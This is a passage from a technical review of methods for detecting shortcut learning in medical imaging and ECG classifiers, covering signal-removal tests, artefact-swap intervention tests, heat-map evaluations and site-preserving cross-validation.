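The formula failed in a different way for CheXpert. The internal score of 0.79 was close to the 0.77 and 0.76 observed elsewhere, and the "corrected" estimate of 0.72 was too low. The shuffled score of 0.57 shows that the histogram contained a weak clue to the diagnosis, but this clue was useless at the other hospitals, where the shuffled network scored 0.45 and 0.50. The formula assumes that a model uses everything in the histogram that could help it. The ordinary network probably made little use of the clue, since its score fell so little at the other hospitals.

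The estimate can also be too optimistic. Ong Ly and colleagues warn that it is not a strict lower limit, because it misses any shortcut that shuffling destroys. The COVID-19 X-rays may be an example. The model scored 0.64 in Toronto, below the estimate of 0.68, and shuffling would destroy a shortcut based on the shape or position of a printed marker.

### What shuffling misses in an ECG

A shuffling test can miss the main trace a filter leaves in an ECG. A filter changes the strength of different frequencies, and frequencies depend on the order of the samples. Shuffling makes neighbouring samples almost uncorrelated and spreads the record's power evenly over all frequencies, as in white noise. This removes the gap left by a notch filter and the empty band above 200 Hz in a record resampled from 400 Hz. A low-pass filter remains visible only indirectly, because it lowers the QRS amplitude,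 and the histogram of sample values can't distinguish this from a naturally small QRS. A shuffled score of 0.5 would therefore not prove that an ECG dataset is free of filter shortcuts.

Ong Ly and colleagues note that the formula works with any transform that hides the medical signal and keeps the artefact. Two transforms proposed here might suit filters better than shuffling, but both need testing.

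Phase randomisation is one way to remove the medical signal. A Fourier transform describes a record as a sum of sine waves, each with an amplitude (its height) and a phase (its position in time). The researcher keeps every amplitude, replaces the phases with random ones and adds the waves up again. This turns the heartbeats into noise but leaves the strength of each frequency unchanged, including any gap at 50 Hz.

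Some medical information would also survive. A steady heart rate of 75 beats a minute produces peaks at 1.25 Hz and its multiples, and a wide QRS has more of its power at low frequencies than a narrow one. Keeping only the frequencies above about 150 Hz, where the heart contributes very little, would reduce this leak but also discard the gap at 50 Hz.

The other proposal is to keep only the parts of the trace between heartbeats. Between the end of one T wave and the start of the next P wave, the heart is electrically quiet, so the trace consists mostly of amplifier noise, mains interference and muscle activity. Training data made from these stretches would contain the low-pass filter's effect on the noise but no QRS. The stretches would all need to be the same length, because a longer gap reveals a slower heart. They would also be short, and a 0.3-second stretch can separate frequencies only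 if they are at least about 3 Hz apart, so it would not show a notch 0.17 Hz wide.

No single transform keeps every artefact and removes all the medical information:

| Feature of the ECG | Shuffled samples | Random phases | Stretches between beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the rounding step | kept | lost | kept |
| Zeros added as padding | kept | mostly lost | lost |
| Gap from a notch filter | lost | kept | too narrow to see |
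| Low-pass cut-off | only through the QRS | kept | kept if there is enough noise |
| Empty band above 200 Hz | lost | kept | kept |
| Heart rate | partly kept | kept | lost if lengths are equal |
| Height and width of the QRS | partly kept | partly kept | lost |

Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024), in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*, trained networks on Fourier transforms (frequency plots) of lung CT scans in four categories: normal, COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia. Accuracy fell from 70% to 54%. The researchers could not tell whether it fell because the networks lost medical information or because they lost the bias, partly because the network's design suits ordinary pictures better than frequency plots.

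They preferred a wavelet transform, which separates coarse and fine detail but preserves where each is in the image. With this transform, accuracy fell from 59% to 50% on everyday photographs but only from 70% to 69% on the CT scans. They interpret stable accuracy as a warning of acquisition bias. This is weaker evidence than a true signal-removal test would give, because a wavelet transform leaves much of the anatomy recognisable, so signs of disease could have kept accuracy on the CT scans stable.

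### Blacking out the lungs

A simpler method is to hide the organ that shows the disease. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) resized chest X-rays so that the shorter side was 360 pixels, then hid most of the lungs behind a central black square up to 300 pixels wide. They trained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to identify which of four public collections each image came from. With the largest square, the AUROC for separating any two collections was between 0.93 and 0.999.

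The researchers tried to remove two obvious clues by evening out the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions. With a smaller black square, the scores were still between 0.92 and 0.997.

The labels in this experiment were the names of the collections, not diagnoses. But in most COVID-19 studies at the time, all the positive images came from one of these four collections, so a model could score well by identifying the collection instead of the disease. Maguolo and Nanni describe a study that reported 98% accuracy using 50 COVID-19 images from that collection and 50 healthy ones from a collection of children's X-rays. AlexNet separated the same two collections with an AUROC of 0.993 when most of the lungs were missing from the images. The 98% accuracy is therefore not evidence that the earlier model could detect COVID-19.

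The edges of an X-ray still show the shoulders, the neck and the size of the body, so a network could have recognised the children by their age. Age is a difference between patients, not a recording artefact, but it would be just as useless for diagnosing COVID-19.

Maguolo and Nanni also used the blacked-out images to check whether another way of testing was fairer. They trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from non-COVID images, then tested it with non-COVID images from a collection it had not seen. With the lungs hidden, a fair test should give an AUROC of about 0.5. The result was 0.68 with the NIH collection left out, 0.62 with CheXpert and 0.36 to 0.42 with the children's X-rays. A score below 0.5 is also a sign of differences between the collections. The network had learned to recognise the collections that supplied its negative examples, and it tended to give the unfamiliar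 children's images higher COVID-19 scores than it gave the real COVID-19 images.

*Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* describes a version in which researchers remove the lungs a little at a time. If the dataset is unbiased, the AUROC should fall to about 0.5 once the lungs are gone. It should stay the same when researchers instead start with only the lungs and gradually add the background. Both tests assume that everything medically useful is inside the lungs, so they would not suit a condition such as an enlarged heart.

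### Small patches of background

Dhar and Shamir (2021), in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets*, trained networks on parts of medical images with no medical content and found that the networks could still classify the images. One of their datasets was Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy images, taken by a camera inside the digestive tract. According to Erukude and colleagues, networks given only a seemingly blank 20-by-20-pixel square from each image reached about 31% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

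Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended the method to 13 widely used cancer datasets. They cut a small patch from each corner and the centre of every image, and trained four common networks on each set of patches. The most striking result was for skin photographs, where networks trained on whole images were right 94% to 95% of the time and those trained on corner patches were right 93.42% of the time.

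However, the networks probably scored 93.42% by giving every patch the same answer, which would not be evidence of a shortcut. All four networks got exactly this score on all four corners, which would be very unlikely if they were using what was in the patches. We would expect it if they always gave the same answer and that answer was correct for 93.42% of the test images. The fair comparison is therefore with always choosing the most common answer, not with the 50% that Okonoda and colleagues use.

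They repeated some of the experiments with the same number of images in each class, which should rule this out. For the skin photographs, they report that accuracy on background patches was still often above 90%, which would be strong evidence of a shortcut. But their bowel tissue results raise doubts about the balancing. One network scored 81.3649% on patches from each of three corners. Its other published scores match those of a network that gives every patch the same label, in a test set where 81.3649% of the images have that label, so the test set can't have been balanced.

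The breast ultrasound results are also odd. In the supposedly balanced experiment, the four networks correctly classified 83% to 86% of patches from the bottom left corner, but only 61% to 63% of whole images, which include that corner. The corner may contain a real artefact that is hard to find in the full image, or the files may have been prepared incorrectly.

Some background patches contain tissue. A slide of bowel tissue may have no background, and even a tiny patch can show a colour or texture that differs between healthy tissue and cancer. Results from background patches are most convincing when the corner of the image is empty, as in Kvasir, and the researchers report AUROC or balanced accuracy.

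### Labels that the image can't contain

Researchers can also leave the images intact and choose a label that has no medical connection to them. A team at Dartmouth Health and a veterans' hospital in Vermont trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reported that the team used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of arthritis. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gave the AUROC as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

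Recognising the hospital could explain at least part of these scores, because eating habits vary by region. If 63% of patients at one hospital and 37% at another of the same size avoided refried beans, a network that recognised only the hospital would reach an AUROC of 0.63. Dartmouth Health lists clinical site markers and differences in X-ray equipment among the clues that AI models often rely on.

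The team tried to remove clues such as the X-ray machine's manufacturer and the clinical site, with little success. When one pattern became unavailable, the networks switched to others, according to Dartmouth Health. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

Still, the scores may not have come only from artefacts. Knee X-rays show bone size and the amount of surrounding soft tissue, which give clues to a person's sex and weight. If men in the study drank more beer than women, a network could have predicted beer drinking partly from bone size. That may be one reason the score for beer was higher than the score for beans. A label is a clean test for artefacts only if it is unrelated to any patient trait the image shows, including age, sex and build.

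According to Health Imaging, the researchers caution that a model that can learn such a variable may not use it when trained for another task.

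## What happens when only the artefact changes?

In an intervention test, a researcher changes one artefact in a patient's record and compares the model's output before and after. The patient and the disease are the same in both versions, so any difference in output must come from the edit. Such a difference is the most direct evidence that a model uses an artefact.

In the earlier example of an embedding with two numbers, a probe gave the same result whether or not the diagnostic model used the number that marked the hospital. Changing that number from +1 to −1 shows whether the model uses it. The model's output stays the same if the number has a weight of 0, and falls by 2 if it has a weight of 1.

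In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of comparison into a "spurious score". They took images that lacked the artefact and that the model didn't assign to a chosen class, added the artefact, and measured the share that the model then assigned to that class. They treated a model as reliant on the artefact if the score was above 0.85, and as not reliant on it if the score was below 0.1. The score only registers changes big enough to flip a prediction, so it helps to measure how far the outputs move as well.

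### The same skin lesions with and without ink

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma detector that was already approved for sale in Europe. They photographed 130 skin lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, before and after marking the skin with a surgeon's violet pen. They also cropped the pictures to cut out the ink. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

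| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 moles) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms, but the AUROC fell by only 0.047. AUROC depends on the order of the scores, and the ink raised the melanoma scores of most lesions, so much of the order stayed the same. In a clinic that marks only some lesions, the AUROC could fall further, because marked moles could score higher than unmarked melanomas.

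The cropped pictures gave better results than the pictures with no ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It also cut out other surroundings and made the lesion fill more of the frame.

The researchers suggest that the network learned to link ink with melanoma because ink was more common in the melanoma images it trained on. That is plausible, but ink could also cause errors because the network had rarely seen it in training. The test shows that ink changes the diagnosis. Finding out why requires checking the training data.

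The same group later tested scale bars, which differ between manufacturers. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six manufacturers' bars to pictures of 130 lesions. Without a bar, the network correctly classified 87.9% of the moles as benign. Four of the bars reduced this to between 0% and 43.9%, where 0% means that the network called every mole a melanoma. Two bars also significantly lowered the AUROC, from 0.953 to 0.848 and 0.520.

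The other two bars had no significant effect on the share of moles the network cleared. Adding a bar was therefore not enough by itself to change the result, and something about the particular design mattered.

### A filter-swap protocol for ECGs

A similar test could show whether an ECG network relies on a hospital's filter. Parts of it have been tried before. Zhao and colleagues filtered the same ECGs in several ways and compared the readings, the scale-bar experiment swapped one manufacturer's mark for another's, and Adebayo and colleagues counted flipped predictions. The combination proposed below, including its sham filter and range of doses, still needs testing.

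Suppose hospital A uses a 150 Hz low-pass filter, hospital B uses 25 Hz, and most of the heart attacks in the training data came from A. The network may have learned that a smooth trace means a healthy patient.

1. Take records from hospital A that played no part in training, from patients with and without heart attacks.
2. Pass each record through hospital B's whole chain, including its high-pass, low-pass and notch filters, sampling rate and rounding step.
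3. Run a source classifier on the altered records. It should now assign most of them to hospital B. If it doesn't, the swap has missed part of the site signature.
4. Score both versions of each record with the diagnostic network and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat with a sham filter that changes the records by the same amount but doesn't resemble either hospital's filter.
6. Repeat both at several strengths.

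Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are the best scale for measuring the change because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. A move from 0.95 to 0.97 is larger in log-odds than one from 0.50 to 0.60 (0.53 against 0.41), although the change in probability is smaller. In the earlier worked example of training, the best model's weight on the artefact was 2.94. Switching the artefact from +1 to −1 would lower that model's log-odds by 5.88 for every patient, enough to take a score from 0.95 to 0.05.

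Comparing pairs also needs far fewer patients for the same precision. Suppose log-odds vary between patients with a standard deviation of 2, and the filter's effect varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.5. Comparing 100 patients from A with 100 from B then gives a standard error of 0.28, while comparing 100 records with their own filtered versions gives a standard error of 0.05.

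The sham is needed because a network may react to any unfamiliar change. One candidate is a filter that weakens frequencies around 15 Hz, with its strength adjusted until the root-mean-square difference from the original matches that of the real swap. It would also alter the QRS, but in a way that neither hospital does. Much of the QRS lies near 15 Hz, so this sham could hide more medical information than the real filter, and it would be safer to use several different shams. Researchers should also run the records through the software with all its filters switched off, to check that loading and saving them changes nothing.

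Besides imitating hospital B, the low-pass filter can hide signs of disease, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. A lower score in sick patients is therefore not enough to show a shortcut. The patients without heart attacks help here, because they have no signs of a heart attack to lose:

| How the network behaves | Scores of sick patients | Scores of healthy patients | Effect of the sham |
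|---|---|---|---|
| It treats B's filter as a sign of health | fall | fall | small |
| It needs detail that the filter removes | fall | change little | could be similar |
| It reacts to any unfamiliar change | shift | shift | similar |

Real results may be a mixture of these. If label and source are completely coupled, the dataset has no healthy patients from hospital A, and the researchers would have to collect some.

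They could vary the dose by lowering the cut-off in steps. With the Butterworth filter described earlier, a 50 Hz wave keeps 97% of its height at a cut-off of 100 Hz, 82% at 60 Hz, 54% at 40 Hz and 24% at 25 Hz. If the network's output changes steadily with these percentages, a fluke is unlikely. If the output barely changes until the cut-off approaches hospital B's setting, and the sham has no such effect at any strength, the network has probably learned to recognise that setting.

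The swap only works from a wide frequency band to a narrow one, because in practice nobody can undo a low-pass filter. A 25 Hz Butterworth filter reduces a 200 Hz wave to 1/64 of its amplitude. Restoring the wave would also multiply by 64 any noise and rounding error that the machine added after filtering. So the protocol can test whether hospital A's patients seem healthier with B's filter, but not whether B's patients seem sicker with A's filter. The second test requires unfiltered recordings from hospital B.

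### Changing which device the sick patients came from

Researchers can also leave the records alone and change how the artefact correlates with the diagnosis in the training data. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) did this with laser-and-sound images of the calf, used to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The images came from 295 people and two devices of the same model.

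A source classifier identified the device with an AUROC of 1.0, even after the researchers had corrected the artefacts they knew about. It still reached 0.98 on patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, when it could use all the laser's wavelengths. The features that identified the device were therefore spread through the image.

They then trained disease detectors on sets of 96 people. Every set had 48 healthy and 48 sick people, and 48 from each device. Only the combination changed, which they measured with the phi coefficient:

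φ = (sick on 1 × healthy on 2 − sick on 2 × healthy on 1) ÷ √(all on 1 × all on 2 × all sick × all healthy)

With 24 people in each of the four groups, φ is 0. With 12 sick people on device 1 and 36 on device 2, φ is (12 × 12 − 36 × 36)/(48 × 48) = −0.5. At −1, all the sick people are on device 2. For comparison, the two hospitals in the first section's example have a φ of 0.42.

The test set had 64 people, 16 from each group. From their results, the researchers calculated what the AUROC would be if the groups were mixed in other proportions. These are some of the values in the supplement by Bender and colleagues:

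| φ in training | Test φ = −1 | Test φ = −0.5 | Test φ = 0 | Test φ = +0.5 | Test φ = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| −0.25 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The detector trained at φ = −0.5 scored 0.82 on test data with the same link between device and disease, so an internal test would have made it look better than the detector trained on balanced data. On test data without that link, it scored 0.68, while the detector trained on balanced data scored 0.77. At a training φ of −1, the detector learned only the device.

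The individual figures are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.57 to 0.79 for the 0.68 and 0.64 to 0.88 for the 0.77. The pattern across the nine training levels is more convincing, and it also appeared in a second type of network. Bender and colleagues saw bias even at a φ of 0.25 in either direction, where one device supplies 30 of the 48 sick people and the other 18.

This experiment shows that the link between device and disease causes the shortcut, which the ink test could only suggest. It gives less information about individual patients, because nobody appears in the test set on both devices. The two devices were also different versions of the same device model, so the effect might be smaller with identical machines.

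### Changing how strongly the network encodes an attribute

Shortcut testing (ShorT) changes the network's internal representation instead of the record. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues designed it for attributes such as age, which are hard to edit in an X-ray and may be legitimate clues to disease (*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, 2023).

The network has a shared part that turns the image into features, and two small output layers, one for the diagnosis and one for the patient's age. During training, Brown and colleagues multiplied the gradient from the age output by a chosen number before it reached the shared part. A positive number makes the features carry more information about age, while a negative number trains the shared part to discard it. The researchers trained five networks with each of 25 numbers, producing 125 networks that encoded age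 to different degrees.

For each network, they froze the features and trained a simple model to predict age from them. A large average error meant that the features held little information about age. They also measured how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age, which they call separation. A separation of 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade of life. If the network uses age as a shortcut, separation should be negatively correlated with the age error.

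They tested this on detecting fluid around the lungs in the NIH X-rays. They also dropped some patients to make the age difference between sick and healthy people larger or smaller:

| Training data | Age difference | Average AUROC | Correlation of age error with separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 |
| Balanced | close to zero | 0.883 | 0.116 (not significant) |

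The method detected a strong shortcut when one had been planted and none when the age difference had been removed. Among networks that encoded age equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade in those trained on balanced data and 47% in those trained on biased data. So the amount of age information in a network's features is very weak evidence of whether the diagnosis depends on it.

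In the data for a skin model, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the model was worse at recognising acne in older people. Changing how strongly it encoded age did not significantly change that gap. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut probably isn't the cause, and suggest other explanations, such as acne looking different in older patients. But the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the correlation between age encoding and the gap was −0.177 (p = 0.07), not far from the −0.224 they accepted as evidence of a shortcut in the X-rays.

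They tried the method on age and race but not on hospitals. In principle it would transfer easily. The second output layer would predict the hospital, and the gap would be the difference in correct detections and false alarms between hospitals. Three problems could get in the way:

- If all the sick patients come from one hospital, the gap can't be calculated. Discarding the hospital would also mean discarding the diagnosis, because the two labels are the same.
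- Brown and colleagues warn that the correlation isn't reliable unless the networks cover a wide range of encoding. Site signatures can be so easy to detect that training may not be able to suppress them.
- Hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are, which can produce a gap without any shortcut.

Unlike Winkler and colleagues' ink test, ShorT also requires training a whole family of new networks, so an outsider can't use it on a finished product. It tests whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much damage the shortcut does.

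### Edits made by generative models

Some features are too complicated to add or remove by hand. A generative model, trained to produce realistic images, can make a counterfactual, which is a version of a patient's X-ray with one thing changed. A researcher can use the model to alter a suspected artefact and see whether the diagnosis changes. The researcher can also use it to find the smallest change that would flip the diagnosis, then look at what was altered. If the lettering changed but the lungs didn't, the diagnostic network is relying on an artefact.

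These edits are harder to trust than a line of ink. *RoentMod* (2025), which describes a model that modifies chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts, says that an earlier counterfactual method produced hallucinations and that radiologists had not evaluated its images. A hallucinated shadow in the lung could change the diagnosis because it looks like disease, even if the model ignores the artefact.

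Generated images can also differ from real ones in ways nobody sees, as Zhang and colleagues' contrast detective showed. Comparing an edited image with the original file is therefore unfair. It's better to compare it with the same X-ray after it has gone through the generative model with no edit requested, so that both images carry the generator's marks.

### Can heat maps show what to change?

An intervention test needs a suspected artefact, and heat maps are a popular way to look for one. They colour each part of an image by how much it influenced the output. Many calculate the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. Grad-CAM, another common type, uses the features inside the network and produces a coarser map.

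Heat maps can work well when the artefact occupies its own area of the image. In the ink experiment, they highlighted the violet marks. In the photoacoustic study, Bender and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM maps over the test images. As the link between device and disease grew stronger, the highlighted area moved from the middle of the tissue towards the edges and the region above the skin. When the link was strongest, the highlighted area formed an arc that matched a known noise pattern.

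A heat map can point to a shortcut in one corner of an image, but it has no particular place to point when the shortcut covers the whole image, as a filter does. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) distinguishes these two kinds of shortcut using small everyday pictures. Its "local" shortcut was a line of three coloured pixels in one corner, like a marker on an X-ray. Its "global" shortcut was faint noise over the whole picture, like a slight distortion from a camera lens.

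A heat map could be misleading on an ECG. A low-pass filter changes the QRS most, so a network that detects the filter may well rely on the QRS. The heat map would then highlight the part of the heartbeat that a cardiologist would examine, and the network would seem to be detecting disease. A heat map shows which part of the input the network uses, but not which feature of that part. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) similarly calls a Grad-CAM picture a measurement and not an explanation.

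Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps on networks with planted shortcuts. Using X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images in one class. They then compared these networks with ones that didn't use the artefacts. The four types of heat map usually picked out the tag when the test image contained it, but none reliably revealed the blur, which is the closest of the three artefacts to a filter.

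The heat maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag even when the network ignored it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For hand X-rays, maps from networks that used the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, and maps from networks that ignored it still scored 0.46 to 0.61. For dog images, the simplest type of map scored slightly higher when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when the network relied on it (0.71).

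They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a heat map. Heat maps made people a little more cautious, but the median was still neutral, even when people were told about possible shortcuts. The only group with a median of 2 knew what to look for and used a different method, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user defined in advance.

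Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, were more optimistic. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts after adding one of three artefacts (a tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark edge) to between 0% and 100% of the positive X-rays. They then measured how many of the artefact's pixels were among the top 10% in the heat map. Gradient-based methods did poorly, and one of them, guided backpropagation, scored about the same whether or not the network used the artefact. SHAP, which estimates how much each patch of the image contributes, worked very well for tags but poorly for the lines. Attri-Net, a network designed to produce its own maps, gave the most balanced results.

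All three of these artefacts were visible and had a definite position, so we can't learn much about filters even from the good results. Both studies used an intervention test to identify the networks that relied on an artefact, and judged the heat maps against that test. Adebayo and colleagues used the spurious score, while Sun and colleagues counted only images whose prediction flipped when they added the artefact.

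One reason for the false alarms may be that heat maps respond to whatever stands out. In experiments with watermarks and image lightness, *Feature salience* (2026) found that explanations depended on how conspicuous a feature was, not on how informative it was for the task. *RoentMod* also cites studies in which heat maps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones, which means such maps can't reveal much about what the network has learned.

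Automatic shortcut detectors, like heat maps, can raise false alarms. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detectors on artificial embeddings, and three flagged a shortcut every time in data that contained none. Any method of this kind needs to be tested on clean data first.

Human readers may be part of the problem. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations often contain a lot of information about a network's reliance on an artefact, but in a form that people can't perceive. Newer methods therefore combine many maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into labelled segments and averages the heat within each one, which can expose an artefact whose position varies between images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025)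 looks for patterns across a dataset, and describes its evidence as correlational. Both methods still rely on location, so they could also miss a filter.

Dividing an ECG by frequency might be more useful than dividing it by time. A researcher could weaken one narrow band at a time, say 5 Hz wide, and plot how much the model's diagnosis changes. A large change above 100 Hz, where the heart contributes little, would be a good reason to try the full filter swap. This proposal also needs testing.

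### Unknown artefacts and imperfect edits

An edit can only test an artefact that someone has thought of. Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues could not work out how their network recognised the origin of an ECG, so they would not have known what to swap. A negative result also doesn't rule out other artefacts. If a network can recognise the hospital from either the filter or the padding, changing the filter alone may have no effect. The protocol therefore begins by swapping the whole chain. If the output changes, researchers can then swap one step at a time to find the cause.

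The edit can add artefacts of its own. A digital filter often distorts the start and end of a record, because it has no samples from before or after the recording. Filtering also produces voltages between the original rounding steps, and applying hospital B's filter doesn't remove the effects of hospital A's. A tag pasted onto an X-ray may have sharper edges than a real one. DeGrave and colleagues avoided some of this by swapping real side markers between COVID-19 X-rays, though a cut-out patch can still have a visible border.

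Recording the same patient on both hospitals' machines would avoid editing and would include artefacts that nobody has identified. Schmitt and colleagues had this kind of data in their twice-scanned slides, although they didn't test whether a diagnosis changed. A slide stays the same between scans, but between ECG recordings the heart rate changes and the electrodes may end up in slightly different places. An ECG version would therefore also need two recordings on the same machine, to show how much the diagnosis varies when the equipment stays the same.

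## How should the test data be split?

Splitting the data by hospital can reveal that a model depends on something specific to its training hospitals, even if nobody has identified what that is. An intervention test, by contrast, can only check for an artefact that someone already suspects.

Ordinary cross-validation divides the records at random into equal parts, called folds, and holds out each one in turn. This hides shortcuts because every fold contains the same sites, with the same association between label and source.

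*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) combined 103,438 ECGs from five sources. One Chinese source supplied 42% of the ECGs but 95% of those with atrial flutter, a fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers. Ranking the ECGs only by whether they came from that source would give an AUROC of 0.79 for atrial flutter in random folds. If the test fold came from a single source, every ECG would get the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5.

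Two other ways of splitting the data keep all of a site's data in the same fold. In leave-source-out validation, each fold is one hospital or dataset. Site-preserving folds each contain several sites, grouped so that the folds have a similar mix of diagnoses.

| Split | Test fold | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | some patients from every site | memorisation of single records | shortcuts based on the site signature |
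| Leave-source-out | one whole site | a drop in performance at an unfamiliar site, and how much this varies | shortcuts that also work at the left-out site |
| Site-preserving folds | several whole sites | an average drop at unfamiliar sites, even if each site is small | the same shortcuts, and failures at individual sites |

### Leaving out one ECG source at a time

Leave-source-out validation is supposed to predict how a model will perform at a new hospital. To test this, Leinonen and colleagues held out one of their five sources to represent the new hospital. They estimated performance from the other four, first with four random folds and then with one fold per source. Next, they trained a model on all four and measured its true performance on the fifth. They repeated this until each source had been held out once.

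The table shows the estimated AUROC minus the true one, averaged over the five repeats. A positive error means the estimate was too high. The standard deviation (SD) shows how much the error varied between repeats. Each AUROC is an average over the heart conditions the models had to recognise.

| Model | Random folds, average error | SD | Leave-source-out, average error | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
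| Residual network | +0.112 | 0.113 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | 0.026 | −0.030 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | 0.041 | +0.001 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | 0.033 | +0.004 | 0.026 |

Random folds overestimated performance for all four models. Leave-source-out estimates were close to correct on average for three of them, but underestimated the transformer's performance by nearly as much as random folds overestimated it. They also varied more than the random-fold estimates for every model except XGBoost. When the researchers combined average error and variation into one figure, leave-source-out did better for all four models, although only slightly for the transformer.

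Five repeats are too few to measure these averages precisely. For the residual network, the standard error of the leave-source-out average is about 0.06, so the true bias could be well above or below zero. A developer with five hospitals should give as much weight to the spread of the five scores as to their average.

Artefacts probably don't explain all of the overestimate from random folds. Hospitals also differ in their patients and in how their doctors label ECGs. One source used a different coding system, and the researchers had to estimate which of its abnormal ECGs had a normal rhythm. Another had more ECGs than patients, and without patient identifiers, random folds could have put the same person's ECGs in both the training and test data.

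For models trained on only one source, random folds within that source also overestimated performance elsewhere in 19 of 20 combinations of model and source, by up to 0.134.

Leinonen and colleagues consider random folds suitable when several hospitals develop a model for their own use. For a model meant for other hospitals, they recommend leave-source-out validation, but warn that it can underestimate performance when there are only two or three sources. Leaving out one of three hospitals removes much of the variety in the training data, whereas the final model trains on all three. Developers who also need to choose between models need a second, inner round of leave-source-out validation for that choice. If they choose using the scores on the left-out hospitals instead, the chosen model's score will tend to be too high.

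They also suggest using a classifier to predict each ECG's source from different inputs, as a quick check of whether the sources differ enough for the split to matter. Always guessing the largest source was right 42.4% of the time. A network given only the diagnoses was right 62.5% of the time, and one given the ECG, age and sex was right 96.9% of the time. Adding the diagnoses to the second network's inputs raised its accuracy only to 97.3%. Differences in the recorded diagnoses therefore explain only part of how recognisable the sources were.

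Padding may explain some of the rest. The network needed about 16 seconds of signal, so the researchers added zeros to shorter ECGs. One source had only ten-second ECGs and another had ECGs lasting from 6 to 144 seconds, so the amount of padding was a clue to the source.

### Keeping many small sites whole

Leaving out one site at a time is less practical when a dataset has hundreds of sites, some with only a few patients. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour slides and genetic data, is one such dataset. Howard and colleagues studied six types of cancer in it and found that a network could recognise which hospital had supplied a slide, with an average AUROC of 0.964 to 0.998 depending on the cancer. A network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623 at the same task.

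They divided the hospitals into three site-preserving folds and used an optimisation program to decide which hospitals to group together. For k folds, the program minimises this sum over every fold and every category of patient:

error = Σ (patients of this category in the fold − all patients of this category ÷ k)²

If 90 patients have a mutation, for example, the program tries to put 30 in each fold, which is impossible if one hospital supplied 70 of them. The folds were as well balanced as random ones for 32 of the 58 features that the researchers tried to predict. For seven features, all in colorectal cancer, at least one fold had more than ten patients too many or too few in one of its groups.

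They then trained networks to predict each feature, once with random folds and once with site-preserving ones. The AUROC was 0.069 lower on average with site-preserving folds, and the change ranged from a rise of 0.042 to a fall of 0.291. Of the 56 features that seemed predictable with random folds, 51 scored lower when whole sites were held out, and 20 were no longer detectably better than chance.

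| What the network predicted | Cancer | Random folds | Site-preserving folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry | colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucus-producing tumour | colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| No progression within three years | squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| ALK gene fusion | squamous lung | 0.678 | 0.404 |

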